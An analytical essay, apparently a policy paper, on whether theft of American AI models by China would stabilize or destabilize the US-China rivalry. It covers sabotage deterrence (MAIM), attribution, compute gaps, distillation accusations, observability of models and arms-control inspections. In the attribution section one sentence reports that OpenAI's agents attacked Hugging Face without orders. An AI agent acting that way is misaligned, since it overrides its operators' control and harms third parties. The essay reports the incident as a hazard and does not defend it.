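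Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research on their own. One difficulty is that companies approach this line gradually. Amodei already describes AI as speeding up the development of its successors, and nobody has identified the day this began. Companies can also get closer to the line without aiming at it because, as Abecassis says, a model that is better at programming in general is probably also better at AI research. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2026) raises the possibility that the arrival of human-level AI will be "neither discrete nor observable".

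Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts enforce words such as "reasonable" without defining them precisely. Delaney adds that NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a member shot it down, but that Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot.

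These examples only partly support Hendrycks and Khoja's argument, because they involve attacks that governments already regard as hostile, and any uncertainty is about how bad an attack has to be to draw a response. Training a model is an ordinary commercial activity, and the two governments would have to agree that at some point it stops being one before a vague threat against it could work. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once officials understand the stakes. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, but it took a world war and the destruction of two cities to change that.

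The threat of sabotage also depends on how much warning rivals would have. Abecassis thinks a recursion might be over in days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months to years. Rivals would also have to see the recursion happening. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) casts doubt on whether they could, while Hendrycks and Khoja hope inspections would make it easier.

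A theft would make the line apply to both countries. If an American model could run a recursion, a copy of it in China could too, given enough chips. American officials who thought the line justified sabotage would then have to consider Chinese data centers as targets too, but they could not threaten a project they did not know about.

### Identifying the attacker

Nuclear deterrence depends on knowing whom to retaliate against. Wildeford and Delaney argue that advanced AI could imitate another country's methods well enough to hide who was behind an attack. They also imagine an attack by a swarm of AI agents with no clear operator, which may leave nobody to punish. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without orders. If something similar happened during a crisis, officials might struggle to tell an accident from an act of war.

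Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a government whoever the saboteur is. This is a fair answer to the objection as Wildeford and Delaney put it, but it fits poorly with another part of Hendrycks and Khoja's case, in which the first steps on the escalation ladder warn the rival that it has crossed a line. For sabotage to work as a warning, the rival has to know who is behind it. If an American training run fails for no apparent reason, the company may mistake the sabotage for a fault, repair it and continue without learning what China will tolerate.

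When the Americans did recognize sabotage, they would probably suspect China first. Waltz thought it an advantage of bipolarity that each power knows who its rival is, but here that clarity would lead to error. Delaney argues that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it has less chance of competing. If the Americans blamed China for a Russian attack, a crisis could begin between two governments that had been content with the balance. The danger would be greater after a theft, because officials who had just found Chinese spies in a laboratory's computers would be quick to blame them for the next failure.

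### Who would carry out the threat

Wildeford and Delaney think fear of escalation could deter China from sabotage. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on a data center would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller go further and say the threat of sabotage is not credible, because neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney gives more weight to the concentration of most computing power at a fairly small number of sites.

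A crisis over sabotage would resemble the auctions that Fearon describes, in which the side that cares more tends to win. If Chinese leaders believed their state's survival was at stake, while most Americans saw the project mainly as a way to get further ahead, China could show more resolve despite having weaker forces. Delaney similarly suggests that the United States might back down because the American public would care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, though he recognizes that American politicians might refuse to look weak. Neither side could be certain how much the other cared, and a limited attack could turn into a war if both overestimated their own resolve.

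According to the RAND critique, this uncertainty would make each government study the other's AI work with near paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They say their proposals reduce it by adding inspections, talks about limits, and an orderly series of steps in place of a sudden attack.

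That is a good defense of the talks and the inspections. It is less persuasive for their advice that countries avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Fortification might frighten a rival, but it also makes an attack less tempting, so the result of leaving projects exposed depends on which of these effects is stronger.

Sabotage could also become routine instead of remaining a threat. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round each chooses sabotage. Adding the possibility of destabilizing new weapons or of attacking first makes the model less stable. As in the exercises Abecassis describes, the two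 countries would damage each other's projects without either giving up. This could still count as stability in the narrow sense if both kept to the lower steps of the ladder.

### Restraint and resilience instead

Mazarr has since proposed the reverse of MAIM. He wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects, to keep up with each other's progress, and to disperse, hide and defend their data centers. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would give one country control over the other. As far as he can tell, Chinese officials also see a gradual contest and do not think they are approaching a decisive defeat. Frelinger and Mueller likewise recommend making American AI harder to disrupt, drawing on the steps that steadied the nuclear rivalry, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy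 for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026).

If Mazarr is right about the pace of AI progress, stronger defenses would remove a temptation to attack and leave China with little to fear. But if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that AI recursively improving itself could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one, the same defenses would shut out China's spies and protect the project China most wanted to stop. Keeping the balance would then depend more on the promises Mazarr proposes than he thinks it should, since he says the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

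*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines what would make such a promise credible. It adapts models in which a state tries to show that it is willing to fight, so that the state instead tries to show that it would not abuse an advantage. The leading state sends a signal, and its rival decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader may later gain a decisive advantage and choose whether to exploit it. The signal changes what the leader would gain from exploiting that advantage, so a promise the leader could break without losing anything should not reassure the rival.

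Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a successor without that rule, a commitment that might require some sacrifice. He doubts that Americans would accept such a strict limit. If they did, a Chinese government with a stolen copy could test whether the model refused, which no American assurance could prove. The copy would be weaker evidence about the next model, which the Americans might train differently.

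## Whether stolen AI would leave two equal powers

Stealing a model would not give China the chips to run many copies, the people who know how to build the next model, the customers who pay for it, or an army trained to use it. In many of the arguments about parity and sabotage, though, a stolen model is a way for China to catch up with the United States.

### What a thief leaves behind

China's biggest shortage is chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China. Chinese factories also cannot make enough of the very fast memory that AI chips need. According to 80,000 Hours, about two-thirds of China's AI compute will come from American chips by the end of 2027.

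Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but they mostly rent them in data centers abroad, especially in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented servers and fly home with it. A foreign data center that depends on American suppliers is a poor place to hide a stolen American model, so China would probably have to run it on chips at home. It would then have less compute for the model than the national total suggests.

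Electricity is a smaller obstacle for China, which has plenty of it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that American developers face tightening limits on grid capacity and permits.

The weights also contain no record of what the engineers tried and abandoned. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the AI research group Epoch AI, points out that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can borrow published ideas. Stolen methods would save some of that work, but a company would still need staff to use them. According to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

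Income from AI products helps fund the next model. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. A stolen model that the Chinese government kept secret would earn nothing.

Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, treat adopting AI in national security organizations as a separate race from inventing it. China has already started adopting it. According to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system that runs on a DeepSeek model. Officers who already use one model could probably switch to a stolen one sooner than officers who have never used any.

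### How far apart the two countries are

The size of the gap between Chinese and American models depends on the test. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, Epoch AI finds that since 2023 the best Chinese models have matched the scores of the best American ones an average of seven months later, with a range of four to 14 months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that this lag is not a forecast of how long China will take to reach today's American level. ChinaTalk's December 2026 article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for a while before release.

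Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese models could grow to nine months. The US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and American laboratories had made distillation harder. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined measure, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 47. Changes to the index explain a little of that difference. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reported that an earlier Moonshot model ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's measure in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September.

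The gap almost disappears on Arena, a site where people compare two answers and vote for the better one. Fortune (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points in March 2026, a lead that means voters would prefer the American model's answer in about 56 of 100 comparisons. People asking ordinary questions would barely notice the difference. But a government planning for war cares more about difficult tasks, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software, and tests of those tasks show a wider gap.

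Estimates of the US lead over China in AI compute differ. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon from 2021 to 2023, wrote in Foreign Affairs in January 2026 that American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies around 10 percent, a ratio of seven to one. ChinaTalk reports an estimate of about 16 to one from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

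Both estimates can be right, because the higher one compares only the leading laboratories, including the compute that Chinese ones rent abroad. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is used outside the top laboratories. If American companies had 70 units and their leading laboratories used 32, while Chinese companies had 10 and theirs used 2, the ratio would be seven to one between the countries and 16 to one between the laboratories. The estimates also come from different times, and the gap may have widened between them. 80,000 Hours gives 16 to one for the two countries, but that ratio does not fit Kahl's shares and may be a simplification of the laboratory estimate.

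Other published ratios count different things. In *China's AI compute centers*, Tao (2025) cites Epoch figures that give China 15 percent of the world's compute, which would put the ratio near five to one. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power each year as China, presumably counting chips that American companies design and Taiwan manufactures. The laboratory ratio is the best guide to who will build the next model, but the national ratio is more useful for a war in which each government could take over its companies' data centers.

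### The same model on unequal hardware

If both governments held identical model weights, but the United States could run 160,000 copies at once and China only 10,000, officials who put a single question to the model would get equally good answers in both countries. A general who needed one plan for moving one division would be no worse off with fewer copies.

The difference appears in work that takes many attempts. Suppose both governments spend a week looking for a way into a well-defended computer system, and in that time China can make 1,000 attempts and the United States 16,000.

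| Chance that one attempt succeeds | China finds a way in | The United States finds a way in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The extra copies matter most for problems of moderate difficulty, because both governments solve the easy ones and usually fail at the nearly impossible ones. The table's figures are correct only if the attempts are independent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real American advantage would be smaller than the table shows.

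China could also run smaller, cheaper versions of the models it stole. Epoch describes how developers distilled DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) at a time, into a smaller model that uses 14 billion. The score fell from 97.3 to 93.9 percent on a mathematics test, but from 71.5 to 59.1 percent on a harder science test. A thief with the weights could make such models itself, and no American company could cut off its access to the original. The Americans can shrink their models too, though, and if the savings help both countries equally, the ratio between them stays the same.

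The two governments may differ in how much of their country's compute they can use. If American agencies had 5 percent of the national total, they could run 8,000 copies of the model. A Chinese government that took over all of its country's compute could run 10,000. The United States could also requisition data centers, but only by taking them from paying customers, and a president might be slow to do that before a war started. In a short crisis, identical weights could therefore bring the two countries close to military parity despite very unequal hardware. In a long war, or in building the next model, the American advantage in chips would matter much more.

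### What Chinese companies have taken

The public record consists mostly of accusations of distillation. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February 2026, and on April 23 the White House science office issued a memorandum accusing "foreign entities, principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models. The office added that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputed that claim within a day, citing the cybersecurity abilities of GLM 5.1, a Chinese model.

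Anthropic's later accusations involved much larger numbers. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of making at least 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, stresses that nobody has independently verified such counts. By September Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives Anthropic's total for five Chinese companies as more than 180 million messages in five months.

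The broadest accusation came on September 8 in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (another name for Zhipu), and described networks of intermediaries that resell access to American models and hide who is using them. They listed GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

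Beijing called the charges unfounded and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". It also said that distillation is common across the industry, which does not address the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

None of these accusations is a confirmed case of a state stealing a leading model's weights, but such a theft could have happened without becoming public. Spies who succeeded would keep quiet, and a company that found out might do the same.

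### How much the copying explains

The three agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Fedasiuk (2026) disagrees in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in its trial-and-error training, and expects that ending distillation would slow China but not stop it. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly describes distillation as helpful but "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress.

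Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, the Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold compute advantage should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets China recover about six and a half of them. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months, and distillation is worth about two doublings, or four times as many chips. Epoch's essay gives a separate guess that distillation saves several-fold on compute, but probably not tenfold. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

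These estimates agree fairly well, but they rest on thin evidence. The Institute for Progress relied partly on experiments with DeepSeek's R1, and its answer also depends on the ratio it starts from. Starting from Kahl's seven to one would give a lead of about nine months before any distillation, not 13. According to CNAS, nobody can measure the effect of distillation directly, because researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without American models' answers, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data they do not have. Chinese models do especially well at programming and mathematics, but that fits equally well with developers copying those skills and with developers choosing to work on them.

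Anthropic says its recent defenses have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the gap between American and Chinese AI widens over the next year, that will be some evidence that distillation accounts for much of China's progress. The evidence will still be hard to interpret, because the United States restricted chip rentals at about the same time.

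If the Institute for Progress is roughly right, distillation has moved China forward by several months, which is far short of parity. Distillers also learn from models that American companies have already released, whereas a thief could copy one that was still secret. Stealing weights could therefore make the two countries' best models equal, at least until the next American release, something distillation has not done so far.

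### Unequal powers and Waltz's theory

Kahl expects the rivalry to produce "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which each country leads in a different part of AI. The United States has the best models and most of the compute, while China may do better at spreading slightly weaker but cheaper models around the world and at putting AI into machines and factories. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are more interested in efficient models, widespread use and physical machines than in reaching human-level AI first. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), freely available models need less compute to use, so Chinese factories can collect valuable industrial data even without the best chips. China has nearly nine times the American volume of industrial robots, according to Stanford's index.

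Waltz's argument about bipolar stability does not require two equal powers. In 1979 he ranked states by their combined standing in population and territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence. The Soviet economy was perhaps half the size of the American one, but the Soviet Union's combined capabilities put it far ahead of any third state. By this standard, China's status as a pole does not depend on stealing a model or closing its seven-month lag in AI.

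If the world is already bipolar, Waltz's theory gives weaker support to the claim that theft would make peace more likely. The calming effect of bipolarity would predate the theft, so parity in AI would have to help in some other way, such as by removing a fear of domination.

However, one kind of inequality is a problem for Waltz's theory. His great powers could look after themselves, whereas Chinese AI companies depend on the United States for most of their compute and perhaps for half of their progress in catching up. The Hindustan Times article compares China to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but can never overtake it. A government in that position has to worry that its rival will cut it off. Mueller's warning about Japan in 1941 applies here, because the United States had stopped selling Japan oil and Japanese reserves were running down.

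If China stole the weights of an American model, it would no longer depend on American companies for access to the model, but it would need American chips even more, because the model would be most useful to a country that could run many copies. Chip restrictions would then hurt China more, and Washington would have more reason to tighten them once it discovered the theft.

Asymmetry could also leave both governments believing they were in decline. American leaders might focus on their shrinking lead in models, and Chinese leaders on their growing lag in chips. Copeland's theory treats fear of decline as the main danger, and it allows two rivals to feel that fear at the same time. In the Cold War, each superpower worried most about the fields where the other was ahead.

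### Whether there would still be two

Chinese developers regularly publish the weights of their leading models, which puts good AI within reach of many states besides the two poles. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. According to *China's AI Heist* in Foreign Affairs, such models increasingly run on laptops. Russia or a smaller country might also steal an unreleased American model.

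If every government had the same weights, differences in AI strength would come mostly from how much compute each country had and how well it used it. According to Kahl's figures, American companies hold about 70 percent of the compute, Chinese companies 10 percent, and everyone else 20 percent. This distribution looks more like one pole than several, and suggests that widespread copying would hurt China's claim to be the second AI power more than the American claim to be the first. China would still have its factories and army, so there would still be two poles by Waltz's broader test.

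Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* reports that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates plan to invest over £100 billion in AI, and predicts that such spending will give middle powers more leverage over Washington and Beijing. But it adds that most of them accept continued dependence on one or both. By Waltz's standard, a state that depends on a great power for chips is not a great power itself, whichever AI model it runs.

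AI companies are harder to classify because they, not governments, build the leading models. The Council on Foreign Relations describes their power as comparable in some respects to that of countries. But they still rely on a government to protect their data centers, and a government can restrict what they sell and to whom. Waltz counted only states as powers, and there is little reason to add companies that their governments can shut down.

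Open-weight models could affect peace without creating a third pole. A third state with a capable model could break into American or Chinese systems and leave each power suspecting the other, much as Russian sabotage might. The spread of these models also depends on Chinese companies, which could stop releasing them. Epoch notes that Alibaba has shown signs of moving toward closed models. Beijing would also have good reason to keep a stolen model secret, since publishing it would reveal the theft and give everyone else the model.

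## Whether each side can see what the other has

If the Chinese government kept a stolen model secret, the two countries would be roughly equal in AI without the Americans knowing. Waltz thought two great powers could watch each other well enough to avoid the worst mistakes, but he was thinking of armies, factories and alliances, which outsiders can observe. An AI model is a file on a company's servers, and even the company may not know everything the model can do.

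### Which kind of clarity AI threatens

A theft would leave little doubt about who the rival is, but it is harder to know who is behind a particular act. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, points out in a volume with colleagues that companies lead most advanced AI development and have their own timelines and incentives. A company's misstep could therefore start a crisis that neither government wanted.

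AI could make the consequences of war less clear, but only indirectly. If a government could no longer tell whether its rival's software was able to find its own submarines, its doubts about the rival's strength would also make it unsure what a war would lead to.

Of the conditions for bipolar stability, each side's clear view of the other's strength is the most vulnerable. A long-range missile needs a launcher, fuel, a crew and a road or railway, so anyone who can photograph the sites can count the missiles. Before American analysts had such photographs, they badly overestimated the Soviet force. An official estimate in early 1960 projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. In September 1961, after a year of pictures from reconnaissance satellites, the estimate fell to between 10 and 25, still well above the true number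 of about four.

The first figure for Soviet missiles was at least 35 times too high. Analysts had based it largely on what they thought Soviet factories could produce, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting that the country was turning out missiles like sausages. Satellites settled the question because it was about the number of large objects on the ground. A photograph of a data center shows roughly how much hardware it holds, but not how good its AI models are.

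### How badly anyone can measure a model

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of AI tests, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Both were for ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. It scored 99.9 percent with a second harness, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view.

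Both scores are valid. The foundation treats the lower one as the fair comparison between companies, while the higher one is closer to what a customer with the right software could get. An intelligence analyst reporting how strong Astra was would have to choose between them. A thief who copied the weights without the surrounding software might get the weaker version, at least until engineers had rebuilt the rest.

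METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, has a similar problem. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR gave three different time horizons for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not consider them robust. A month earlier it had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The best models, which governments most want to compare, had become too capable for the test to measure well.

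ARC Prize and METR could at least run the models they were testing. Outsiders usually cannot run a model that a company has not released. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, so the public saw some of its work before anyone outside could test it. Chinese companies have been less secretive, since many publish their weights, but that openness would probably not extend to a military project or a stolen model.

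Jason Ross Arnold, in a commentary for AI Frontiers, doubts that rivals can watch each other closely enough for MAIM to work. He cites the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, when senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. This suggests that American intelligence agencies had given them little warning, even though DeepSeek published its research and the officials were watching China closely.

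Each country still has a rough idea of the other's strength, which is enough for Waltz's argument about self-reliance. The broad ranking has been steady for years, with American models several months ahead on most combined measures. The two countries are uncertain about narrower questions that could matter more in a crisis, such as how good a secret model is at breaking into air-defense software and whether the rival has a copy of it.

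### What a theft does to each side's knowledge

A theft would give the two governments very different pictures of their rivalry.

| | What China knows | What the United States believes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | Roughly how far its own models are behind | It leads by some months |
| After a secret theft | How the stolen model performs on any test it likes | It still leads by some months |
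| After the Americans find out | The same, but it may get no newer models | The lead has gone, and China may have taken more |

Stealing an American model would give China unusually good information about it. Chinese engineers could run the model on their own military problems thousands of times, study how it fails, and find abilities the American company had overlooked. After a while they might know it better than its developers do, but they would still be guessing about any newer model.

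The victim would have trouble ruling out a theft. Suppose American officials think there is a 20 percent chance that China has copied a model, and that an investigation would find traces of a successful theft 60 percent of the time. If the investigation finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 9 percent, because out of every 100 cases, 8 are thefts that the investigation misses and 80 involve no theft. A careful government would keep planning for a theft that probably never happened, but officials might instead mistake the result for proof that they were safe.

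China could not use the stolen model to deter the United States while the theft was secret, because a capability cannot affect a rival's decisions if the rival does not know about it. The Soviet Union had this problem with Dead Hand, a system meant to retaliate if Soviet leaders were killed. Americans learned of it only after the Cold War, so it cannot have made any Cold War president more cautious. It may still have calmed Soviet leaders, who had less reason to launch in a hurry if they trusted it to work.

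A model stolen in secret could calm Chinese leaders in the same way, and it would give the Americans no new reason to attack. While the theft stayed secret, the main danger would be that the two governments disagreed about their relative strength, which Blainey saw as a cause of many wars. For example, Washington might take a firm line over Taiwan because it believed it could blind Chinese radar, when Beijing had already used the stolen model to find and fix the radar's weaknesses. Each government would then expect the other to back down.

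Beijing could avoid this by revealing what it had, but it would then lose much of the benefit. The Americans would search their companies' computers, close off the route used for the theft and change the systems that the model had helped China study. China therefore has the strongest reason to hide the model in the same circumstances where revealing it would do the most to prevent a miscalculation. A government might compromise by hinting at new abilities without explaining them, but hints are easy to dismiss as bluffing, and many American officials would remember Khrushchev's boasts.

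### Ambiguity as the danger

Kreps thinks uncertainty about AI is more dangerous than AI itself because it worsens the security dilemma. She sees the risky period as the one before artificial general intelligence arrives, when everyone knows something important is coming but nobody can see how close anyone is. The longer this period lasts, the more chances governments have to misjudge each other. She therefore prefers fast progress that others can see to slow progress in secret.

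Kreps also expects the technology itself to help, because a sufficiently capable system could forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions and alert leaders to effects they had missed. Governments and companies would each build their own simulation systems but agree on common assumptions and formats, so that adversaries could start from similar forecasts. She accepts that these systems will sometimes be wrong, and that errors could compound across successive decisions if officials trusted the output too much.

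Her historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But the atomic bomb already existed when those crises happened. The uncertainty shrank when satellites let each superpower count the other's missiles, and when both had enough weapons that some would survive an attack. The example is therefore better evidence that visibility matters than that speed does.

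Most of Kreps's argument depends on each government being able to see the other's progress. She assumes that governments can observe test results, the size of training runs and other signs of progress, even if companies keep the details private. She also admits that an open country could be at a disadvantage if its rival stayed secretive, and that China might prefer to hide its progress. The volume's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make transparency less likely. If it does, a faster race would produce more secrecy, and her two conditions would work against each other.

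Theft would also give China a clear view of American progress, while the United States would see less of China's progress than it thought. China would have no reason to share what it knew.

### Watching a rival closely enough to threaten it

Under MAIM, each government must know when its rival's project has become dangerous enough to sabotage. Arnold names four obstacles. Counting chips and data centers misses improvements in algorithms. A breakthrough may come faster than spies can report it. The work is spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying may also provoke a crisis, because an agent close enough to monitor a project is usually close enough to steal from it.

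He worries that American analysts could overestimate or underestimate China's progress. They might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing program and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, or they might miss a new model design altogether. China could also hide some of its progress to avoid sabotage.

A simple example shows why false alarms are hard to avoid. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is close to dominance, and that the available indicators would detect a real breakthrough 90 percent of the time but would also raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there was none. Out of 1,000 such situations, 45 would bring a correct alarm and 95 a false one, so about two alarms in three would be false. Suppose also that the rival's dominance would do the worried government 300 units of harm, and that sabotage would certainly prevent it but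 would cause a crisis that did 80 units of harm. Sabotage is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the rival is close to dominance is above about 27 percent. After an alarm that chance is 32 percent, so the government would attack a project that it thought was probably harmless.

Hendrycks and Khoja give Arnold the same answer they give the RAND critics, that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and not from MAIM. They also think the threat of sabotage is the most likely way to improve visibility, because states will not accept inspections without a strong reason. Their proposals include chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centers.

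MAIM's defenders are right that it did not create the problem. But their reply does not show that deterrence can work before the inspections exist, when the threat of sabotage would have to persuade governments to accept them. If officials came to see sabotage as a normal response to an alarm, false alarms would also become more dangerous.

Arnold thinks spying is easier for China for now, because American laboratories are poorly protected and the Chinese state can monitor its own citizens more closely than the American government can. Successful Chinese espionage would therefore reduce China's false alarms about the United States, but not American ones about China. If the United States later found the spies, it would have to decide whether they had come to watch, steal or sabotage.

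### The arms-control "dead zone"

Rivals with dangerous weapons have sometimes solved this problem by letting inspectors in. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume as Kreps, argue that AI belongs to a "dead zone" where inspections hardly ever work. They consider how easily an inspector can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the technology is spread through the economy and armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely to detect cheating, and if the technology is also widespread, looking closely exposes many other secrets.

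Nuclear power is hard to distinguish from nuclear weapons work without inspection, but it is confined to a small number of special sites. An inspector in a reactor learns little about the country's tanks or factories. Checking an AI model could require access to its algorithms and training data, and to information about how companies and armies use it. A government might want a limit on military AI and still refuse inspection, because being inspected would harm it more than the limit would help.

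Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognize. They point out that governments have previously changed how recognizable a technology is. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways, but by the 1970s the missiles sat in remote underground silos, while the space rockets stayed above ground. Military planners wanted missiles that could survive an attack, and the visible difference was a by-product. For AI, leading states and companies could form a cartel that required distinct hardware, marks or safety procedures for military systems. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing markets.

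A cartel of this kind would help each government see where its rival used AI, but it would reveal much less about how good that AI was. A stolen model could also run as easily on unmarked hardware as on marked hardware.

Theft also changes what each side risks by allowing inspections. Once China had copied an American model, the United States would have less to lose by showing it to Chinese inspectors, though it would not know this. China would have more to lose from American inspectors, who might recognize the model. China would then object more strongly, and it could give the usual reason that inspections expose secrets.

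### Whether knowing more makes a race safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models an AI race in which knowing what rivals have usually does harm, whereas the argument so far has assumed that such knowledge is good.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *x* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s* for the winner's *s*. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

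Suppose two teams know everything about each other, and the leader has a capability advantage of Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the trailing team can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The trailing team therefore holds back as long as *es* is no larger than Δ, and the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller. The chance of disaster is 1 minus that level. With *e* at 1, an advantage of 0.5 gives a 50 percent chance of disaster, and an advantage of 0.1 gives 90 percent.

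If neither team knows anyone's capability, even its own, it cannot tell whether the race is close. Cutting safety makes it a little more likely to win and certainly makes winning more dangerous. Each team then chooses a safety level of μ/2*e*, again up to a maximum of 1. The formulas give these results for two bitter enemies, with *e* at 1, when capability can vary by up to 2:

| What the teams know | Average chance of disaster |
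|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

If capability varies only by up to 1, the figure rises from 50 to 67 percent when each team knows its own strength. It stays at 67 percent when each also learns its rival's, so that knowledge adds no harm on average.

The model implies that an accident is less likely if a theft stays secret, a consequence that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman do not discuss. If both governments know that a theft has closed the gap, Δ is zero and disaster is certain. If only the thief knows, the victim may still believe it has a large lead and take full precautions. The thief can then win by being very slightly less careful, so both projects stay almost perfectly safe. However, secrecy also makes a diplomatic miscalculation more likely.

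This result depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relax this assumption, so that a small lead raises the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. They call a race more decisive when a small lead raises that chance by more, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

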